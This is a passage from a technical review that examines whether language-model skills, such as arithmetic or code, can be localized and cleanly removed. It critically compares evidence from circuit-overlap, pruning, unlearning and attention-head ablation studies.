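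The amount of overlap between circuits is weaker evidence of composition than the nesting of the copying circuit. For most pairs of circuits, the shared activations made up 20 to 30 percent of all the activations in the two circuits combined, rising to 36 to 42 percent for related operations such as reversing and swapping. The largest circuit contained 39 percent of the model's activations, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 24 percent on this measure. The nesting, however, comes from a model that learned only these string operations.

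In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) studied general language models, mainly Microsoft's Phi-4. They define a primitive as a minimal computational operation in reasoning, such as retrieving the nearest city when planning a route. They took the model's activations at one layer as it worked on problems, sorted them into 50 clusters, and labelled each cluster using the text around its tokens. They then averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads over the tokens in a cluster to get a vector they could add to the residual stream.

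Adding the nearest-city vector while Phi-4 looked for the shortest route through a set of cities increased the share of nearest-city routes by up to 56 percent. Vectors also worked across tasks. A vector extracted from a simple exercise in naming the first point of a path made Phi-4 mention the first city more often when it planned routes. In Llama-3-8B, adding two vectors together made the model perform a task that combined both operations, but this failed in some other models.

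These results support the idea that some operations serve several tasks. They are weaker evidence about the effect of removing an operation, because a model may respond to an added vector without normally depending on it. Lippl and colleagues came closer to testing removal when they subtracted the vector for computing distances, which made Phi-4 less likely to compute distances.

### How far reuse extends

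The amount of sharing depends heavily on the size of the components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task and multiple-choice science questions, in five models of up to four billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10 percent of components with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

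When circuits were made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, switching off another task's circuit hurt a task about as much as switching off its own. The difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points with one attribution method and 5.4 with another. When circuits were made of single neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Most of the large shared components were MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block while using different neurons inside it.

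Some of the overlap may also come from the search method. The circuits that the two attribution methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, where 1 would mean identical circuits. Circuits that the first method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so that method may favour certain components whatever the task.

The measured overlap also depends on the cut-off for importance. In Gemma-9B, *K-MSHC* (2025) found about 20 percent overlap between grammar and arithmetic when the circuits included weaker heads, but the strongest heads barely overlapped across tasks. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes the opposite pattern for contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse content from its prompt. Searches on different relations returned different heads but repeatedly recovered a strong shared component that also worked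 for other relations.

Two tasks can also use the same head for different purposes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that similar tasks share many heads, that unrelated tasks often use different ones, and that a head used by several tasks may produce a different output in each. Overlap is therefore weaker evidence that skills are built from shared parts. The practical worry may remain, because switching off such a head would still damage both tasks even if they had no operation in common.

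### An artificial task with known parts

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which skills depend on which. Michaud and colleagues therefore designed a task with known dependencies, called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input begins with control bits $c_i$, followed by task bits $x_j$. Every control bit has its own set of task bits, $I_i$, and no two sets overlap. The correct answer is the parity of all the task bits whose control bit is on:

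$$y = \Big(\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\;\sum_{j\in I_i} x_j\Big) \bmod 2$$

Suppose there are three control bits, each responsible for two of the six task bits 1 0 1 1 0 1, in order:

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The last row is a composite task. A network could solve it from scratch, or it could solve the two simple tasks and take the parity of their answers, 1 and 0, which is again 1.

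In the main experiment, each of four simple tasks was to compute the parity of four bits, and the composite task was to compute the parity of all 16. The network had to find these 16 bits among 64. Within two billion samples, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task when training included the simple tasks, compared with none of 40 when they trained on the composite task alone. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks compute the four small parities in one layer and combine them in the next.

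That can't be the whole explanation. Networks with a single hidden layer have no later layer in which to combine the results, yet 19 of 40 learned the composite task when training included the simple ones, though more slowly. The experiment also tested whether networks learn skills, not where those skills are located. A network may need a simple skill to learn a complex one but not use the same neurons for both afterwards.

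### Pruning for one skill and recovering another

To study where skills are located, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of tasks, each with three simple tasks and their composite. They then tried to remove a network's ability to do one composite task while keeping its ability to do the other. They pruned neurons, starting with those that mattered least for the task they wanted to keep, and then trained the network a little more on that task. They pruned as many neurons as they could while this training still brought accuracy on the task back to 98 percent.

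The unwanted skill was often still partly recoverable from the remaining neurons, but in some networks it was lost permanently. The outcome varied with the network's width and its random seed, which sets the starting weights, even though the tasks were the same.

This result is the main experimental support for the view that skills are hard to isolate, but it supports the composition argument less directly than it may seem to. The two families had no control bits, task bits or simple tasks in common, so nothing in the problem required them to share neurons, yet some neurons mattered to both. Training gives a network no particular reason to keep separate skills in separate neurons. Entanglement can therefore arise without any shared primitive, and two unrelated facts could become entangled in the same way.

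Michaud and colleagues could also undo the entanglement. They trained the network further on the skill they wanted to keep and added a group-lasso penalty to the loss:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Here a group $g$ contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty. If both weights shrink in proportion, the penalty falls at a constant rate to zero, so training keeps pushing unneeded neurons toward zero. After this training, the researchers could remove more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

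The entanglement between two skills thus depends partly on training, and more training can change it. But this procedure preserves only one skill and allows the others to be lost. Removing one skill while keeping everything else is harder for a general model, because the retain set would have to represent all the other abilities.

### Pruning a language model for Python

Michaud and colleagues also tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about one billion parameters, to a model of Python code. They ranked MLP neurons and residual stream dimensions by estimated importance for predicting Python, removed the least important ones, and trained the remaining model on more Python. For comparison, they removed components at random.

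Pruning by attribution worked better than random pruning at first, but the advantage disappeared with recovery training. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions. The model pruned by attribution returned to the original loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 training steps, and the randomly pruned model was at 1.301 by then. The researchers conclude that the neurons do not seem to divide into Python and non-Python ones, at least not in a way that attribution can identify.

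The attribution scores agreed fairly well with actual ablations for neurons, with a correlation of 0.80 between the logarithms of the scores, but hardly at all for residual dimensions, where it was 0.05, so part of the ranking was close to random. Recovery training could also have rebuilt what the pruning destroyed, in which case equal final losses would be little evidence of where the skill was originally.

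Michaud and colleagues also note that their pruning strategy was simple, that a better one might separate skills more successfully, and that they didn't tune the language-model training for each model size. They tested the pruned language models only on Python, so nobody knows what other abilities those models lost. They also pruned an image classifier to recognize even handwritten digits, but didn't check whether it could still recognize odd ones. In both cases, pruning made a small specialized model more efficiently than training one from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. That is useful for building narrow systems, but it isn't evidence that pruning removes a skill.

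### Whether facts lack dependents

The contrast with facts is the weakest part of the argument. When Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick traced how GPT-2 Medium completes "The capital of France is", they found that mover heads copy the capital to the end of the prompt. Four of the seven mover heads were also used in both the name task and the colour task. Recalling a fact therefore uses some of the same heads as these skills, although the four shared heads made up only a quarter of the full circuit.

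Facts also share components with one another. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compared the circuits for 200 factual questions in GPT-2 Large and found that pairs of circuits overlapped considerably more than random sets of the same size. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that, before unlearning, models more easily recalled facts with many strong connections to other facts. An unlearning method that raises the model's error on the facts to be forgotten reversed this relationship, so that better-connected facts became less likely to survive. The paper's explanation is that these facts depend on weights they share with other facts to be forgotten, and the method changes those weights repeatedly. The correlations were modest, between −0.14 and −0.25, and another unlearning method only weakened the original relationship.

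Even the best evidence that sharing causes damage is about knowledge rather than skills. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul and Rudner (2026) made six models that differed in how far training had separated the knowledge to be forgotten from the knowledge to be kept. At the same level of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much of the knowledge to be kept under two unlearning methods. Under a third method, the loss was smaller by a factor of 1.3. The data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

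A defender of the composition argument can answer that a fact is only the link between, for example, France and Paris, and that a researcher can break this link without touching the mover heads that deliver the answer. The separate components that Elhelo and colleagues found for individual facts make this reply plausible. But if so, an ability can rely on shared machinery and still be cleanly removable, as long as another part of its circuit serves only that ability, and this could be true of a skill too.

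### The missing premise

Imagine a skill with a circuit of 20 components. Other tasks need 16 of them, and the remaining four serve only this skill. By the composition argument, a circuit that is 80 percent shared should be very hard to remove. Yet a researcher can leave all 16 shared components alone and switch off the other four, which no other task needs. Whether this works depends on what the four do:

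| Role of the four exclusive components | Result of switching off all four | Is clean removal possible? |
|---|---|---|
| One is necessary | The skill fails | Yes |
| Two do the same job, and either one is enough | The skill fails, although switching off only one of the two changes nothing | Yes |
| All four help only slightly | The skill survives with a small loss of accuracy | No |
| One is necessary, but other components can learn its job | The skill fails and returns after further training | Only temporarily |

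The argument therefore also requires that either no exclusive component is necessary for the skill, or other components can replace those that are. The row with two interchangeable components shows that this must hold for the exclusive components as a group, because testing them one at a time would miss a pair that back each other up.

A high percentage of shared components doesn't establish this premise. Even if all of a circuit's components are shared, the connections between them could be specific to the skill, and counts of shared heads and MLP blocks would not reveal those connections.

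The colour task in GPT-2 Medium is a real case that resembles the first row of the table. Of the 28 heads in its circuit, 25 also belonged to the name task, and the other three were content gatherers. When Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 percent, about what random guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9 percent. Interfering with a small exclusive part was enough to disable the skill, even though almost 90 percent of its circuit was shared. But these heads were shown to be exclusive only in comparison with the name task, and other tasks may need them. Bair and colleagues tested exclusivity more broadly in Llama 3.1 8B, where switching off five maths heads hardly changed scores on general benchmarks.

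Li and Subramani tested exclusive components more systematically, and most of their results favour the composition argument. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components that both circuits used from those that only one used, this time counting only components that appeared in every example. Switching off a task's exclusive components generally harmed other tasks about as much as its own, or more. For Boolean logic, the name task and a multiple-choice colour task, switching off these components affected their own task little more than switching off random ones.

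Addition was the exception, because removing its exclusive components eliminated 95 percent of the models' accuracy on addition and only 25 percent of their accuracy on the other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, under the looser rule that a component has to appear in only half the examples to count, addition shared an average of 20 components with another task and had four of its own, much like the imagined circuit. The removal did damage the other tasks, but far less than it damaged addition, whereas the argument implies equal damage.

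This test may overstate how much removing one skill damages others. Li and Subramani counted a component as exclusive if one particular other task didn't use it, but they measured the damage across all five other tasks, so some of the components they switched off could have been used by the remaining four. Switching off only components that none of the five used might have caused less damage, though there would have been fewer of them to remove. The components were again whole heads and MLP blocks, and Li and Subramani could not repeat the test with neurons because almost no neurons were shared.

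Sometimes removing only the shared components, or only the exclusive ones, is not enough to impair a skill. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with a language impairment such as aphasia, using one task about Cinderella and another about a sandwich. In seven cases, the sets for the two tasks had heads in common. In these cases, removing only the common heads never produced the impairment on either task. Removing only the heads that belonged to one set also never produced it, as the missing premise requires.

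The Python experiment suggests that, with further training, other components can often replace exclusive ones. Llama-3.2-1B lost half its neurons and recovered its original performance after thousands of steps of training on Python, even when the removed neurons were chosen at random. A developer who wanted to remove the skill would not provide that training, but someone else with access to the weights could.

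## The case that skills leave a larger and steadier activation pattern

A skill that shares most of its parts with other tasks, as the composition argument describes, might still be easier to find than a fact, because a model uses it on far more inputs. To locate addition, a researcher can run thousands of different sums. Each sum also activates components specific to its digits or wording, but these vary from sum to sum and mostly cancel out in an average, leaving what the sums have in common. A single fact has only a few natural prompts, so there is much less to average.

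Earlier researchers found "skill neurons" and grafted the neurons behind a fine-tuned skill into models that lacked it. The main evidence about general-purpose models comes from Huang and colleagues, who looked for skills in neurons, and Bair and colleagues, who looked for them in attention heads.

### Reworded facts and pooled maths problems

Huang and colleagues began with facts, running their paraphrase test on GPT-J with three localization methods.

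| Method | What it returns for each prompt | Overlap between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | About 15 neurons | 37.3% |
| Causal tracing | The three layers with the largest effect | 32.7% |
| Knowledge circuits | A chain of connected components with 1.6% of the parameters | 7.2% |

The paper's introduction matches these percentages to the methods differently, but its detailed results and its final comparison agree on the figures above.

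Huang and colleagues conclude that individual facts cannot be localized, but the overlaps are not enough to show this. Two random sets of 15 neurons would almost never share a neuron, so an overlap of 37.3 percent is far above chance. The layer result is weaker, since two random choices of three layers from GPT-J's 28 would overlap by about 11 percent. For circuits, the researchers appear to have counted only identical chains as a match, which is a stricter test.

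Another of their experiments is stronger evidence against knowledge neurons. Setting the neurons located for a fact to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer for 72.4 percent of facts, but setting the same number of random neurons to zero lowered it for 82.6 percent. These figures show how often the probability fell, not by how much, so the located neurons could still have had larger effects.

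For skills, Huang and colleagues adapted the knowledge-neuron method to score each neuron over a whole dataset $D$:

$$\mathrm{Score}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\frac{1}{Y}\sum_{m=1}^{Y}\frac{w}{S}\sum_{n=0}^{S}\frac{\partial P_m\!\left(\tfrac{n}{S}\,w\right)}{\partial w}\right]$$

Here $w$ is the neuron's normal activation, $Y$ is the number of tokens in the correct answer, and $P_m$ is the probability of the $m$-th token given the question and the tokens before it. As in the original method, the inner sum adds up gradients as the neuron's activation rises from zero to $w$, here in $S = 19$ steps. Multiplying by $w/S$ turns that sum into an estimate of how much the neuron contributes to the probability. The outer averages are over the tokens of each answer and then over all examples.

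A neuron counts as part of the skill if its score is unusually far from the mean of all neurons, by default more than six times the spread. The printed rule measures spread by the variance, though the standard deviation was presumably intended. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the rule would select neurons that score above 0.06 or below −0.06. It therefore also selects neurons that make the correct answer less likely.

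The researchers split 1,600 problems from GSM8K into two halves and used each half separately to locate neurons. In Llama 2 7B, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 96.4 percent. Each set contained about 0.14 percent of the model's MLP neurons, or roughly 500 of 350,000. Across three models and five datasets, the overlap between halves ranged from 84 to 98 percent.

### What averaging does by itself

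Much of the gap between 37.3 and 96.4 percent could come from averaging alone. Suppose that a neuron's score on one input consists of a stable part plus noise that is independent from input to input, and let $r$ be the correlation, across neurons, between the scores from two inputs. Averaging over $n$ inputs keeps the stable part and divides the variance of the noise by $n$. Two averages over separate sets of $n$ inputs then correlate at

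$$R = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

Take $r = 0.05$, which means that the scores from one maths problem are almost useless for predicting the scores from another.

| Inputs in each average | Correlation between the two averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.84 |
| 800 | 0.98 |

With 800 inputs, the calculation is $800 \times 0.05 / (1 + 799 \times 0.05) = 40/40.95$. The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and a correlation between scores differs from an overlap between the highest-scoring neurons. Still, two halves of GSM8K could agree almost perfectly even if single problems agree very little. Huang and colleagues also found that agreement rose as they added examples. In Llama 2 7B, it was already around 90 percent for the smallest samples of GSM8K, but it started much lower for code.

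They did not pool facts in this way. The 37.3 percent comes from comparing one prompt with another. If the formula applied to overlaps, averaging over 45 wordings of a fact would raise 37.3 percent to 96.4 percent. A fact's neurons could therefore be steadier from prompt to prompt than a skill's, and finding out would require comparing single maths problems with one another.

The score for a single GSM8K example is already an average over the dozens of tokens in the worked solution, many of them ordinary words, while the answer to a factual prompt is often a single token. Scores averaged over any fixed kind of text would stabilize as the sample grew, even if the text required no particular skill. Splitting a random collection of sentences into halves would have provided a baseline for the 96.4 percent figure.

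Huang and colleagues did run one experiment on separate prompts. They wrote 1,000 pairs in which one prompt asked for the answer to a small sum and the other asked for Python code for the same sum. The two prompts in a pair had a coincidence rate of 15.6 percent. The rate was 7.3 percent across all 1,000 answer prompts and 8.6 percent across all 1,000 code prompts. Since a neuron had to appear in every prompt to count, these figures suggest a core of neurons that belongs to the task. However, the prompts for each task also shared a phrase, such as "programs Python code for", and neurons that respond to those words would have appeared every time too.

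Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) provide evidence in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that single inputs are noisy. For each prompt of the name task in GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of every connection instead of estimating it from gradients. The effects still varied widely between prompts, so the variation comes from the model's behavior rather than estimation error.

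A supporter of the argument can reply that pooling is a real advantage. Someone who wants to find a skill has thousands of inputs available, and the average over them is a reliable guide to which neurons matter most for that dataset overall. But the average doesn't establish that the model uses the same neurons on each problem. Someone who wants to remove the skill needs to know that, because the model will still be able to solve any problem for which it uses other neurons.

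### Rewording a skill

The comparison is also flawed because Huang and colleagues reworded their facts but only resampled their maths problems, drawing both halves from the same dataset in the same format. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined both rewording and resampling for the same skills. Their three simple tasks were making a verb agree with its subject, the name task, and completing a range of years with a later year.

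To test the effect of resampling the prompts, researchers drew four batches of 1,000 from a pool of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit using each batch. A widely used search method returned noticeably different circuits for different batches. An improved version was at least as consistent and often more consistent, so some of the instability came from the search method.

Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 verb-agreement prompts built from several sentence templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks, and in a second small model, Pythia-160M.

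Skills can therefore fail the same test that facts failed. The percentages are not comparable, since Wu and colleagues counted connections rather than neurons, but their results remove the main reason for thinking that rewording is a problem only for facts. They also show that a stable average can mislead. If a researcher mixed both groups of templates and split the mixture in half, the averages of the two halves would agree well, but the resulting circuit would describe neither group accurately. Wu and colleagues add that nobody can list every template in which a task might appear, so a circuit found on some templates may not control the model's behaviour on the rest. Training a model to be sparse, which might have forced it to use one circuit for all templates, did not clearly help.

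A skill's algorithm could still be steady even if the components that carry it out change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites research that tracked circuits in the Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training and found this pattern. Similarly, a model might use the same procedure for two templates but carry it out in different components. That would make the skill easier to explain, but anyone trying to switch it off would still have to find both sets of components.

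### What the steady neurons do

If the neurons found on GSM8K are specific to mathematics, erasing them should damage mathematical ability and leave other abilities intact. Huang and colleagues set these neurons to zero and measured the change in performance on several datasets. Emotion contains short texts to classify by emotion, IMDB contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and Code25K contains code snippets. The table gives the changes in percentage points for Llama 2 7B.

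| Neurons erased | GSM8K | Emotion | IMDB | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found on GSM8K | 0 | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Found on Emotion | 0 | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
| Found on Code25K | 0 | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |

The model scored 0 on GSM8K before any erasure, so the zeros in the GSM8K column afterward don't show that mathematics survived. For the same reason, the experiment cannot test whether the GSM8K neurons are necessary for mathematics. It does show that they are not exclusive to mathematics, because erasing them reduced performance on Emotion slightly more than erasing Emotion's own neurons did. Erasing the same number of random neurons changed average accuracy by about half a point or less, so the located neurons clearly matter, and they seem to matter for a wide range of text.

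In Llama 2 13B, erasing the GSM8K neurons again lowered accuracy on Emotion by 16 points but raised accuracy on IMDB by 36 points. Such a large gain suggests that some of these scores depend on how the model phrases or guesses its answers.

The neuron sets for different tasks also overlapped in ways that are hard to explain by skill. Emotion and IMDB both test the recognition of feelings, yet their neurons overlapped by 43 percent, hardly more than the 40 percent for Emotion and GSM8K. Huang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K and Emotion both require reading comprehension and multiple choice. GSM8K and a second maths dataset overlapped by 92 percent, while code overlapped with everything else by only 13 to 15 percent. The neurons' locations therefore distinguish some tasks, although erasing the neurons mostly did not.

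Huang and colleagues also offer a training experiment as evidence that these neurons carry capabilities. Fine-tuning only the located neurons for one pass through the GSM8K data raised accuracy from 0 to 24.5 percent, while fine-tuning equally many random neurons left it at 0. However, when they set the located neurons to zero and trained all the others, accuracy reached 25.4 percent. Training the located neurons was therefore efficient, but the model could do just as well without them. It is also unclear how much mathematics the model learned, because most of the trained models scored close to 25 percent. Huang and colleagues list multiple choice among the abilities that their GSM8K test requires, and 25 percent would be chance if the questions had four options.

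Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test of the same issue in *Math Neurosurgery*, using single weights. They scored each weight by multiplying its absolute size by the size of the activations that pass through it, and added up the scores over a set of maths problems. They did the same for texts unrelated to maths and selected the highest-scoring weights from each set. They counted a weight as specific to maths if it was selected for the maths problems but not for the other texts.

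In Llama 3.2 1B, the sets of maths-specific weights chosen using two random samples overlapped by about 95 percent when each sample had 100 or more examples. When Christ and colleagues deleted all the top-scoring weights for mathematics, without first subtracting those that also scored highly on other tasks, the model lost its reading comprehension and general knowledge as well. With the subtraction, deletion eliminated nearly all maths performance and harmed other tasks about as much as deleting random weights did. The result held for five models, and for maths and non-maths tasks not used to choose the weights.

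This is some of the best evidence that skills can be localized. Many of the weights that mathematics uses are shared, which fits the composition argument, but the weights left after the subtraction are necessary, which contradicts it. However, those weights were shown to be specific to maths by comparing maths with other text, and averaging over more maths problems would not have revealed this. The ability is also not concentrated in one place, since the maths-specific weights made up 1.5 to 1.8 percent of the model, or many millions of weights, and were spread about evenly across the layers. In the example that Christ and colleagues describe, the model's reasoning on a maths question also became incoherent, so the deletion may have destroyed more than the ability to calculate.

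### Finding heads with random knockouts

Bair and colleagues measured accuracy directly, without using gradients. Testing the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time takes 1,024 runs of a benchmark, and repeating the search after each of five removals takes 5,120. They needed 100 runs because they switched off many heads at once, then worked out which ones mattered.

Suppose that switching off heads A and B together costs 30 points, switching off A and C also costs 30, and switching off B and C costs nothing. Head A must account for the whole loss, although nobody tested it alone. With many heads, the same reasoning becomes a regression called Lasso:

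$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\big\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert x\rVert_1$$

$M$ is the number of runs, and $y$ lists the accuracy in each. $\Phi$ has a row for each run and a column for each head, with a 1 if the head was off and a 0 if it was on. $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on, and $x$ contains the unknown effect of turning off each head. The first term penalizes errors in the predicted accuracies. The second penalizes the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to zero so that the regression explains the results with few heads. The heads with the most negative effects are the candidates.

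For GSM8K, Bair and colleagues switched off about 2 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B in each run and scored the model on 100 problems. They balanced the runs so that each head was off about twice. The method can work with so few measurements only if a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. They then switched off the top five heads together and tested the model on the full benchmark.

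Switching off the top five heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by about 41 points on GSM8K but only 1 point on the general benchmarks. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the drops were 60.5 points and 1 point. Switching off five random heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 6 points on GSM8K and at most 3 on any other benchmark. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros still lowered the score by 36.3 points, so unusual zero inputs explain little of the drop.

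The heads also mattered beyond the dataset used to find them. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the heads found on GSM8K lowered the score on a set of plain arithmetic problems by 60.2 points, and disabling the heads found on arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. This is better evidence of a skill than agreement between two halves of one dataset, because GSM8K problems look quite different from plain arithmetic.

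Two attention heads, found in both searches, account for most of the effect. Earlier research had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. They seem to fetch operands, so they count as primitives in the composition argument's sense. A skill can evidently consist of primitives and still depend on some that most other tasks don't need.

For this skill, the pattern is steady for the very few heads with large effects and much less steady for the rest. The 100-run method recovered, on average, half of the top two heads and a third of the top five found by a search that tested every head separately. Bair and colleagues explain that only about two heads have large effects, so the rest of the list is partly noise.

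### Universal heads and missing comparisons

The method sometimes returned universal heads, which Bair and colleagues excluded from the lists and studied separately. They found three in Llama 3.1 8B, three in the 3B model, four in the 1B model, and one each in Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B. When the most damaging one was removed from Llama 3.1 8B, the model answered every programming task in one set with a function that tests for prime numbers. Another universal head attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text, so it may help regulate attention in general and have little to do with any task's content.

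Filtering out these heads makes sense if the goal is to find what is special about mathematics, but it also partly explains why the losses on general benchmarks are small. Mathematics depends on the universal heads at least as heavily as on the maths heads, so the skill as a whole is not confined to a separate module. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a few fairly exclusive heads are necessary.

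It is uncertain how exclusive the maths heads are to maths. The detailed results show how each set of heads affects its own skill and the general benchmarks, but not the other skills in the study, which are programming, rhyming and swearing. The general benchmarks contain little programming and no rhyming or swearing. There is some reason to doubt that the heads are exclusive in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the maths loss was largest, because four of its five maths heads are in the first two layers, where universal heads are also found, and one of them is also listed as a rhyming head.

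An average can also hide a larger drop on one test. Switching off the code heads in Qwen 2.5 7B lowered the general average by 3.7 points, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell by about 9.

### Whether larger models localize skills more

Bair and colleagues report that larger models localize skills more strongly. Their results for GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, only partly support this. Each share below is the points lost divided by the model's original accuracy.

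| Model | GSM8K: before | Points lost | Share lost | MBPP: before | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 69% | 32.2 | 6.9 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 62% | 46.2 | 10.4 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 52% | 58.4 | 11.7 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 50% | 53.6 | 49.0 | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 73% | 37.6 | 34.9 | 93% |
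| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 51% | 36.0 | 36.0 | 100% |

Measured in percentage points, the loss on GSM8K rises from the smallest Llama model to the middle one and then stays level. In Qwen, it rises and then falls so sharply that the 14B model loses less than the 3B model. Larger models often start with higher accuracy, so they can lose more points, and as a share of the original score the loss in the Llama family shrinks with size. The Qwen 14B result is hard to interpret. That model started with a much lower maths score than the smaller Qwen models, perhaps because of how it formatted its answers.

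Two findings better support an effect of size. First, five heads are about 1 percent of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B but only half a percent in Llama 3.1 8B, so a similar drop in accuracy from disabling them means the skill is more concentrated in the larger model. Second, disabling the heads found on GSM8K cut accuracy on plain arithmetic from 85.3 to 25.1 percent in the 8B model and from 68.3 to 14.7 percent in the 3B model, but only from 51.7 to 49.7 percent in the 1B model. The larger models may use the same heads for word problems and plain sums, while the smallest uses different ones. With only three models in the family, these results are suggestive but don't establish a trend.

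### Channels that differ between related models

*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the activations related to an ability are concentrated in fewer than 5 percent of a model's channels. A channel is one of the numbers that a module, such as part of an attention or MLP step, outputs for each token. The researchers ran a general version of Qwen 2.5 7B and a version specialized for mathematics on the same texts and measured how much each channel differed between the two. Most channels differed little, but a few differed a lot. The researchers treated the 1 percent that differed most, or 17,505 channels, as specific to the ability that the texts tested.

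These channels separated languages much better than skills. By chance, two such sets would overlap by 1 percent.

| Abilities compared | Overlap of top channels |
|---|---|
| English maths and Arabic maths | 25% |
| English maths and English science | 68% |
| Arabic maths and Arabic science | 81% |

In models based on Llama 2 13B, the overlaps between English maths, science and code were 82 to 89 percent. If these channels were specific to mathematics, English and Arabic maths should overlap more than English maths and English science do. Jin and colleagues suggest that the high overlaps in Llama 2 may come partly from components that all tasks share, such as the final step that turns vectors into words.

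The method also differs from ablation because it identifies channels that specialization changed, whether or not the model needs them for the task. Jin and colleagues tested the channels by transfer. The maths version had lost much of its ability to answer science questions in nine languages, averaging 12.3 percent compared with 25.5 percent for the general version. Copying part of the difference in weights for the selected channels, which held 4.7 percent of the parameters, raised its score to 16.0 percent, recovering a little over a quarter of the gap, and barely affected mathematics. A larger transfer followed by a short round of training reached 19.2 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for the training alone. The channels therefore carry some of the lost ability, but most of it must depend on the rest of the network or on how the parts fit together.

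### Why heads separated code when neuron pruning did not

Bair and colleagues present code as one of the skills that depend on a few heads, whereas Michaud and colleagues found no clear division between Python neurons and other neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because disabling the five code heads in an instruction-tuned version of the same model lowered its score of 32.2 by only 6.9 points, so most of the ability survived. The more impressive results for code come from Qwen, and even there, the 14B model might have scored exactly zero partly because it stopped writing programs in the form the test requires.

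The experiments also differed in that Bair and colleagues tested whether a few heads were necessary, by removing them and checking what broke, whereas Michaud and colleagues tested whether half the neurons were sufficient, by removing the other half and checking whether Python survived. Both results could hold for the same skill if it needed a few particular heads and also relied on many neurons that serve other text.

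The measures of success also differ. Michaud and colleagues used the average loss over all the tokens in Python files, many of which are easy to predict. MBPP counts a program as wrong if it fails its tests, and one wrong token can be enough to fail them. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply after a change that would look modest in the average loss. For example, if a model has to get 50 tokens right and has a 0.99 probability of getting each one right, it succeeds about 61 percent of the time. Lowering that probability to 0.97 reduces the success rate to 22 percent.

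Pruning by attribution lost its advantage over random pruning only during recovery training. Bair and colleagues tested their models immediately after switching off the heads, so it is fairer to compare their results with those from the pruned models before recovery. Before any further training, both experiments found some separation.

The evidence is mixed on whether attention heads are the better unit for locating skills. Heads control which information reaches the rest of the network, and a task may have few other routes for it. But Li and Subramani found that tasks separated much more clearly when they compared single neurons than when they compared whole heads and MLP blocks, and Christ and colleagues separated mathematics at the level of single weights.

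Nguyen and colleagues give a theoretical reason why training might nevertheless put a function into particular heads. They analysed a small attention model with three heads that all have the same access to the input. The model learns two equally important tasks, A and B. The answer to task B includes the term $aU$, where $U$ is a feature that is always 1 or −1, while $U$ is irrelevant to the answer to task A. The model has to give $U$ the same coefficient in both tasks, and the best compromise is $a/2$, which leaves a squared error of $a^2/4$ on each. They prove that training from small random weights concentrates $U$ in particular heads, although nothing in the design assigns it to them. Removing $U$'s contribution lowers the error on task A to zero and raises the error on task B to $a^2$.

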